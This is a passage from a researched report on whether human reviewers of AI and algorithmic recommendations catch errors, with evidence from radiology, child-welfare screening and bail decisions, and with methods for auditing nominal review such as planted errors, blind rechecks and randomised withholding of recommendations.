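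This change can be reasonable. In 1,000 cases with ten errors, reviewers under the first policy miss about one error and wrongly reject 69 sound recommendations, while under the second they miss three and wrongly reject eight. The second policy leads to far fewer mistakes in total. It is worse only if a missed error does much more harm than a wrong rejection, as it may when the error leaves someone unable to pay rent.

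Very rare errors are even harder to catch. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches by players of a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the benefits office, 5% of all recommendations may be wrong while any one kind of error, such as mixing up two claimants with the same name, turns up once in a thousand cases.

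Professionals also miss rare targets in their real work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The staff missed 30% of the cancers. Inattention may be part of the reason. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's thoughts drifted during a search and attributed most misses of rare targets to this drifting.

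### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Software suggestions add a second difficulty because they give the reviewer a reason to think the case is already settled. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even radiologists with long experience, but later studies have found more mixed results.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with these false findings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected the very experienced readers, but each group supplied only 30 ratings per condition,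 so the study could have missed a modest effect on them.

Training in how AI works may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken an AI literacy course.

The best recent result for reviewers comes from a Strasbourg study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists checked mammograms on which a first reader had already marked suspicious areas. The first reader was a commercial AI system in about half of the cases and another radiologist in the rest. The first reader was wrong in 446 of 1,760 readings, and the four radiologists corrected 213 of these errors (48%). They wrongly overturned 68 of the 1,314 correct readings (5%). The wide gap between the two rates shows that they were judging the images.

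The radiologists were also more critical of the software's readings than of their colleagues'. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a colleague had. Automation bias would have the opposite effect, though some of the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. The radiologists corrected 63% of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless lumps.

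Even so, final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did and the second readers left many of them uncorrected. Reviewers can catch errors well and still not make up for a worse system. The software's manufacturer took part in the study. More than a third of the women had cancer, so cancers and errors were both far more common than in ordinary screening.

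*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in a large Swedish trial of AI in ordinary screening, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. So people and software can work well together, but these totals don't separate out the cases in which the AI was wrong.

### Allegheny County's faulty risk scores

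*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions by call screeners at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave screeners a statistical tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using public records to predict how likely the children are to be reported again or removed from home. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

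The county later found that some database queries had returned zero when the family did have a record, so screeners had seen scores based on incomplete histories. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They excluded reports that the law requires the county to investigate, leaving 11,802 on which screeners had a choice.

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
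|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, all other cases | About 30% |

The lower half of the table is the better evidence. Screeners who saw the same middling score investigated twice as often when the correct score was higher. When the correct score would have triggered a mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. The extra investigations were also useful. In the 11-to-15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

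The result for mistaken labels is weaker. Screeners rejected 43% of them, only 9 percentage points more than the 34% they rejected among all mandatory labels. They also showed no clear sign of correcting scores that were too high but below the top band. They were much better at catching cases where the tool underestimated the danger than cases where it overestimated it.

The screeners had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the call, while the tool used only records. They could also open the county's data system, which still held the correct history that the faulty queries had failed to fetch. They probably didn't know that anything was broken, but they didn't need to, because they formed a view from other evidence and acted on it.

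De-Arteaga and colleagues could not assign the errors at random, and most were small. Some scores also differed because information about a family changed after the call. The "correct" score is only a prediction, so agreement with it does not prove that a child was in danger. The county also did not expect screeners to follow the score every time, whereas naviHealth's case managers had a 1% target.

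The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether later recruits would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about industrial operators. One before-and-after study of colonoscopy gives this worry some support. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of such examinations afterwards.

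### Changes that employers could make

An employer could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has looked at the case. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested software that highlights suspicious areas on mammograms. People who searched each image before seeing the highlights missed fewer cancers than people who saw them from the start, and raised no more false alarms. But searching first takes time that the software was supposed to save. Reviewers may also stick to a wrong first impression. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors disregarded correct AI advice and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, while correct advice turned a wrong first diagnosis into a right one in only 8%.

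Telling reviewers how often the software fails also seems to help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had 175 students sort pictures of cells by their main colour, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on ten of 60 pictures. On those ten, the error rate was 29% among students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% among those who had read that it was 80% correct, and 13% among those who had read that it was 20% wrong. Only the difference between the uninformed students and those who had read "20% wrong" was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. In a later experiment, students who had received a warning still did worse than students who had no AI.

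The uninformed students noticed the AI's mistakes but followed it anyway. Afterwards they estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reports a larger effect in an experiment where the reviewers were AI models. When the prompt made the drafts seem ten times more reliable than they were, the reviewing model checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of documents instead of none. Lijo warns that this result is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

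Lijo's mathematical model of checking is more relevant here, because it shows that an honest error rate can also lead people to check less. It assumes a worker who wants to minimise the total time that checking, repairs and missed errors will cost. If *e* is the error rate, it follows from the model that

catch rate = 1 − *e*₀/*e*

whenever *e* is above a threshold *e*₀, and zero otherwise. The threshold is the average time needed to find an error, divided by the extra time an error costs if nobody catches it. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair but costs 600 if it escapes, so *e*₀ is 5/590, or 0.85%. The worker should catch 83% of errors when 5% of the drafts are wrong, 15% when 1% are wrong, and none when the rate is below 0.85%. A caseworker who learns the true rate will therefore check more only if she had thought the software was better than it is.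 The threshold also depends on who pays for a mistake: if the cost falls on the claimant, the caseworker may see little reason to check at all.

There is less evidence for requiring reviewers to give reasons when they accept a recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on automation when they had to answer for their decisions. Requiring a written reason might have a similar effect, but probably not if it is only a formality. Kunar and colleagues asked people to sign a pledge to do their best, which reduced misses in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers.

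Lowering the caseload gives reviewers more time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure increased reliance on automation. But people don't necessarily use extra time to search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets. Researchers have made people wait before answering, split the display into two parts, and used eye tracking to show them which areas they had not looked at. None of these removed the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

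Becker and colleagues had more success by adding extra targets and then revealing them. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The students found 68.0% of the targets normally and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a target. False alarms did not rise significantly. In another experiment, when all the extra targets were Ts, people got no better at finding Os. A benefits office that planted only mismatched dates of birth might therefore not improve its reviewers' checks on payslips.

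However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each scan. Bainbridge's objection also remains, because the students had no software whose advice they might stop trusting.

### Reasons to expect an error

In each of the clearest successes, reviewers had separate evidence to check the recommendation against. The hotline staff had the call and the records, and the Strasbourg radiologists had the mammograms. An explanation from the software is a poor substitute. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Reviewers also need a reason to consult the evidence, because many of the students and Dratsch's radiologists followed bad advice even with the cells or mammograms in front of them.

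Expecting errors can give reviewers a reason to check. The extra letters, the warning about a 20% error rate and the preliminary questions in Yan's study of a simulated assistant all signalled that something might be wrong. The Strasbourg radiologists had read a summary of the AI's common failures before they started. Frequent errors may not be enough to prompt checking if people have already learned to trust the system. Dratsch's radiologists saw many wrong suggestions, but only after a run of correct ones.

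Feedback can make reviewers more or less willing to report a rare target. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every answer whether they had been right. Most of the time, they learned only that there had been nothing to find, whereas reviewers who get feedback after a planted error learn that there was something to find. False feedback can also mislead an employer about how well the feedback works. When Kunar and colleagues told people, untruthfully, that they were missing about 40% of cancers, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, and were no better at telling images with cancer from images without it.

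Better software makes all this harder, because reviewers then expect fewer errors. One response is to send them only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the benefits office could pick out 200 of its 1,000 monthly recommendations, and these contained 40 of the 50 errors. One case in five would then be wrong instead of one in 20, and reviewers would have five times as long for each. They would need to catch only 11 of the 40 to beat the ten they caught in March. The other ten errors would go through without review, and the plan would fail if the filter shared a flaw with the software, such as treating two people with the same name as one.

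## How to test whether review in an AI deployment is nominal

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It can study its logs, plant errors, recheck a random sample of approvals, or withhold the recommendation in randomly chosen cases. These methods are listed in order of increasing cost and strength of evidence.

### Reading the logs

A log that records only a decision and two timestamps isn't much use. An auditor also needs to know what text was on the screen, which documents the reviewer opened, and whether one click approved several cases.

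| Sign in the log | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Review shorter than the minimum reading time | The reviewer did not read the material in full | That anyone read anything in a longer review |
| Time unrelated to the length or difficulty of the case | Reviewers probably treat all cases alike | Inattention in a particular case |
| Evidence not opened | The reviewer could not have found an error visible only there | That a reviewer who opened it understood it |
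| Many approvals from one click | Nobody judged the cases one by one at that moment | Whether someone had checked them earlier |
| Large differences between reviewers with similar cases | Some reviewers are missing errors or rejecting sound recommendations | Which reviewers are right |

The minimum reading time has to suit the task. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of a photograph that software has labelled as showing a person driving. Confirming the label takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

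Auditors should also define difficulty before they look at review times, for instance by the length of the file or the software's confidence score. Otherwise they may assume that the slow cases were the hard ones.

Logs support the firmest conclusion when they show that a reviewer never opened the relevant evidence. If the benefits reviewer never opened the payroll entry, she couldn't have caught an error visible only there, so her approval was nominal for errors of that kind. The logs can't show whether the software made any such errors that month.

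### Planting errors

Airports have tested screeners with planted errors for more than two decades. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners know that this happens but not when. If a screener reports the weapon, a message appears saying it was fictional, and she checks the real bag again. If she misses it, the system alerts her. The airport records the result in both cases.

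An office can test its reviewers by planting wrong recommendations among their cases. The best source is the software's own past mistakes, taken from complaints and rechecks, because invented mistakes tend to be too obvious. The auditor attaches each mistake to an old case with the names changed and puts it in the normal queue, in the usual format and at an ordinary time of day. The reviewers' supervisor shouldn't know which cases are planted. The office also has to keep approvals of planted cases from having real effects, such as a letter or a stopped payment, and test this safeguard beforehand. With an AI agent, the office can change the text of the permission prompt and nothing else, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers.

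A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers catch 24 of 30, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. Catching 96 of 120 would narrow it to between 72% and 86%. An employer who wants to compare individuals therefore needs far more planted errors than one who wants a figure for the whole office.

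Catching none does not prove that the catch rate is zero. If the true rate is *c*, the chance of missing all *n* planted errors is (1 − *c*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

upper limit for *c* ≈ 3/*n*

so 30 misses out of 30 still leave room for a catch rate of up to about 10%, and 300 out of 300 for about 1%.

The main weakness of testing reviewers with planted errors is that real errors may be harder to spot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes checking this by dividing the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. A ratio well above 1 means that the test overstates how well she catches the system's errors. The same paper describes a 2025 competition in which automated security tools found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, along with 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The organisers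 could calculate a catch rate for the planted flaws (86%) but not for the real ones, because they didn't know how many real flaws there were.

### Rechecking approvals blind

An office can estimate the number of real errors by having experienced staff decide a random sample of approved cases again. They should see neither the recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. The office should also mix in other cases, or the staff will know that every case was approved.

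Gaube and colleagues treat this kind of work as a separate layer of oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in, while a senior radiologist audits decisions and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy.

The sample of approvals gives an estimate of the errors that got through. The office also has to recheck the overrides to learn how many errors the reviewers stopped:

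catch rate = correct overrides / (correct overrides + wrong recommendations approved)

Experts disagree with each other, so two of them should decide some of the cases independently. If they differ on 6% of those cases, ordinary disagreement may explain much of a finding that 8% of approvals were wrong. Experts who apply the same faulty rule as the software, as Michigan's fraud investigators did when they averaged people's wages, will confirm its mistakes.

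### Withholding the recommendation

Unlike these methods, a randomised experiment can show what the reviewers would have decided on their own. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe one in Dane County, Wisconsin, that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. After an arrest, judges there decide whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal record to rate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a crime, and a local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.

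A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Court staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only when the case number was even. The judge always had the police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard more from the lawyers. The first analyses cover 1,891 people.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| People | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signed promise | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
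| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

Judges who saw the score agreed with it in about three cases in four, but they would have reached the same result in about 70% of cases without seeing it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, estimate that showing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The same comparison would help to interpret the 95% agreement rates in Spain and Catalonia. If staff who had not seen the rating chose the same one 94% of the time, they would be agreeing with the software independently. If they chose it 60% of the time, the software would be making many of the decisions.

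Measuring whether the score improved decisions is harder, because nobody knows what a person held on bail would have done if released. Randomisation helps because it should give both groups the same share of people who would commit a crime if released. If judges release fewer of these people in one group, they must have set bail for more of them.

The counts in the first report are enough for a rough version of the calculation. The share of people who were released and then arrested for a new crime was 22.4% when judges didn't see the score and 21.3% when they did, a drop of about 1.1 points in this kind of mistake. The share who were released and stayed out of trouble was 0.7 points higher with the score, so the share given unnecessary bail was 0.7 points lower. The total improvement is about 1.7 points, with a sampling error of about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also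 found no significant improvement, for new crimes or for missed court dates.

They also estimated that the score alone would have made significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judges did, mostly by recommending bail for people who didn't need it, so the judges' disagreements with the score were useful. All these results come from interim data. The same judges also decided cases both with and without scores, so what they learned from the scores may have influenced their decisions in the cases without them.

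In a similar trial in Utah, judges worked from files on a screen with no hearing, which is closer to how most people review automated recommendations. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges demanded cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they had not seen the recommendation, and in 46.1% when they had. Overall agreement with the recommendations rose from about 42% to 48%. The judges weren't rubber-stamping the score, although when they overruled it, their decisions were mostly harsher.

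An organisation could instead remove the reviewer, but it would gain less. The log already contains the recommendation, which would have been the decision without her. Removing her helps only to measure later effects, such as complaints, and the law may forbid it.

A test could also change the recommendations. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received advice from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and others received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, which suggests that their approval was nominal on bias. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

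### Ability to spot errors and readiness to reject

Reviewers with a low catch rate may be unable to recognise errors, or they may recognise them and be reluctant to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate the two. They call the ability to detect errors *sensitivity* and the tendency to report them *response bias*. These correspond to *d* and *k* in the formulas for rare errors, and an auditor can work them out from the catch rate *c* and the false override rate *f*:

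*d* = z(*c*) − z(*f*)

*k* = −[z(*c*) + z(*f*)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1.

Better evidence or training may raise *d*, while letting reviewers reject recommendations without penalty should lower *k*. Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair recommendations as well as inaccurate ones, but an auditor who does the same has to choose a standard of fairness before counting errors.

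### An audit of an AI claims assistant

Suppose a travel insurer uses an AI assistant to read claims and recommend paying or refusing them. A refusal takes effect only when one of four claims handlers approves it. In three months the assistant recommends 4,000 refusals and the handlers override 80, an approval rate of 98%.

The handlers' screen shows a 90-word summary with the reason for refusal, and a link to the claimant's documents, which are typically 600 words. At 650 words a minute, the summary takes eight seconds to read and the documents take 55 seconds. The logs record a median review time of 21 seconds, and handlers opened the documents in only 1,000 of the 4,000 cases. The company assigns claims at random, yet the four handlers overrode 41, 25, 12 and 2 recommendations. The handler with two overrides approved many recommendations in batches of 50, spending less than a minute on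 each batch, although reading 50 summaries would take about seven minutes. Because handlers usually didn't open the documents, most approvals were nominal for errors visible only there. The company still doesn't know how common those errors are.

**Planted errors.** The company takes 60 old claims that it had rightly paid and attaches refusals based on mistakes the assistant has made before. In 30 of them, the summary contradicts the refusal. For example, the refusal says the trip exceeded 31 days, but the summary describes a 12-day trip. In the other 30, only the documents contradict the refusal. For example, the refusal says an illness began before the claimant bought the policy, but a doctor's letter shows that it began afterward. The handlers catch 24 of the 30 errors that they could find from the summary (80%) but only three of the 30 that they could find only from the documents (10%,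 with an interval of about 3% to 26%). The combined rate of 45% means little, because it depends on how many errors of each kind the company chose to plant.

In a blind recheck, senior assessors decide afresh 400 of the 3,920 refusals that handlers approved, and would have paid 32 of them (8%). That suggests about 314 of the approved refusals were wrong. The assessors also agree with 60 of the handlers' 80 overrides. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong refusals that handlers overrode, is therefore about 60 / (60 + 314), or 16%, with a sampling range of roughly 12% to 21%.

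Handlers missed 84% of real errors and 55% of planted ones, so the planted errors were too easy to catch. The two rates are consistent if about 9% of the assistant's real errors are visible in the summary. The company owes money to the 32 claimants it has identified, and it should look for the other 280 or so.

In the next quarter, the company runs a randomised comparison on 1,000 claims that the assistant recommends refusing. It hides the assistant's recommendation and summary from handlers in a random half of these claims. It also hides them in some claims that the assistant recommends paying, so that handlers can't assume a hidden recommendation is a refusal. Assessors then decide all 1,000 claims blind.

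| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the assistant wanted to refuse | 500 | 500 |
| Refusals that assessors consider wrong | 47 | 47 |
| Wrong refusals that handlers prevented | 8 (17%) | 35 (74%) |
| Sound refusals that handlers replaced with payment | 2 (0.4%) | 40 (9%) |
| Wrong decisions in total | 41 | 52 |
| Sensitivity (*d*) | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Reluctance to pay (*k*) | 1.8 | 0.3 |

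The handlers are fairly good at recognising claims that deserve payment. But when the assistant has already recommended refusal, they need much stronger evidence before they pay, and they seldom look for it. Without the recommendation, they open the documents every time and take a median of five minutes.

Hiding the recommendation permanently cuts wrongful refusals from 39 to 12 but adds 38 unjustified payments, and the difference in total mistakes is small enough to be chance. It would also take about 330 hours a quarter instead of 23. The company might first try putting the key document on the main screen, then repeat the planted errors to see whether handlers catch more.

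### How people game the measures

Once reviewers know what their employer measures, they can improve the figure without improving the review. If the insurer disables the Approve button for 60 seconds, the median review time will triple even if the handlers don't read the file while they wait. An auditor should suspect that handlers are only waiting out the delay if many approvals come just after the button becomes active, if long and short files take the same time, or if handlers never open the documents.

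An override quota is worse because it can do harm. Suppose the company requires handlers to override 10% of refusals, or 50 of the 500 in the left-hand column. If they keep the same sensitivity but object more readily, they will stop about 25 of the 47 wrong refusals, up from eight, and overturn about 25 sound ones. If they pick 50 claims at random, they will stop about five wrong refusals and overturn 45 sound ones. They meet the quota either way, and the company can tell which they did only by rechecking the overrides.

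Managers can also lower the override rate. The EDPS reports that when Polish job centres used software to profile unemployed people, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A regulator that treats overrides as a sign of faulty software could encourage managers to do the same.

Planted errors are harder to game, but reviewers may warn each other about them or learn to recognise reused cases, and a manager who wants a good result can plant easy ones. The insurer can guard against this by retiring each case after one use and having someone outside the claims department choose the errors. Comparing the results with a blind recheck would show if the planted errors were too easy. The insurer should also avoid tying pay to any single measure.

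### What regulators ask organisations to record

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article sets no minimum review time or error-detection rate. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Act originally scheduled most of these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so organisations should check which date now applies.

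An organisation could use a checklist or a test to assess whether its human oversight complies with regulation. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give examples of checklist items, such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. The insurer's handlers could satisfy every item and still miss 84% of errors. A test would involve observing whether overseers detect and override bad outputs. Langer, Lazar and Baum concede that testing takes money and expertise, that results may not transfer to another setting, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the test. They suggest using a checklist first and testing where the answers aren't clear enough. Standards bodies were still working out the details when the paper appeared.

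*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026) lists what an organisation should be able to reconstruct after a doctor overrides an AI recommendation: what the doctor saw, the confidence score, the model version, the other information available and whether it was still possible to intervene. It is a post on a European Commission forum by someone promoting a record-keeping framework, and has no official standing. But the list is sensible and applies equally to approvals. One reply adds that some of these facts are lost unless the organisation records them at the time.

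In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, wanted organisations' monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. According to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, the law might then treat their decisions as solely automated. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to document how people will test a system's accuracy, including the criteria, sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. A blind recheck would produce most of this documentation.

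The legal consequences of nominal review in Britain changed on 5 February 2026, when new rules replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (31 March 2026), defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's recruitment guidance says employers may either involve people meaningfully or automate the decision with the safeguards. These include the right to ask for a human review afterwards, which must not be a token one either (ICO, *What are the ADM safeguards?*). An employer with nominal reviewers may therefore have automated its decisions without providing the safeguards. The ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

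The guidance may still change. The British government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September 2026. The Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code is to follow. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator also asked for evidence on AI agents, and that logging was one of the six themes.
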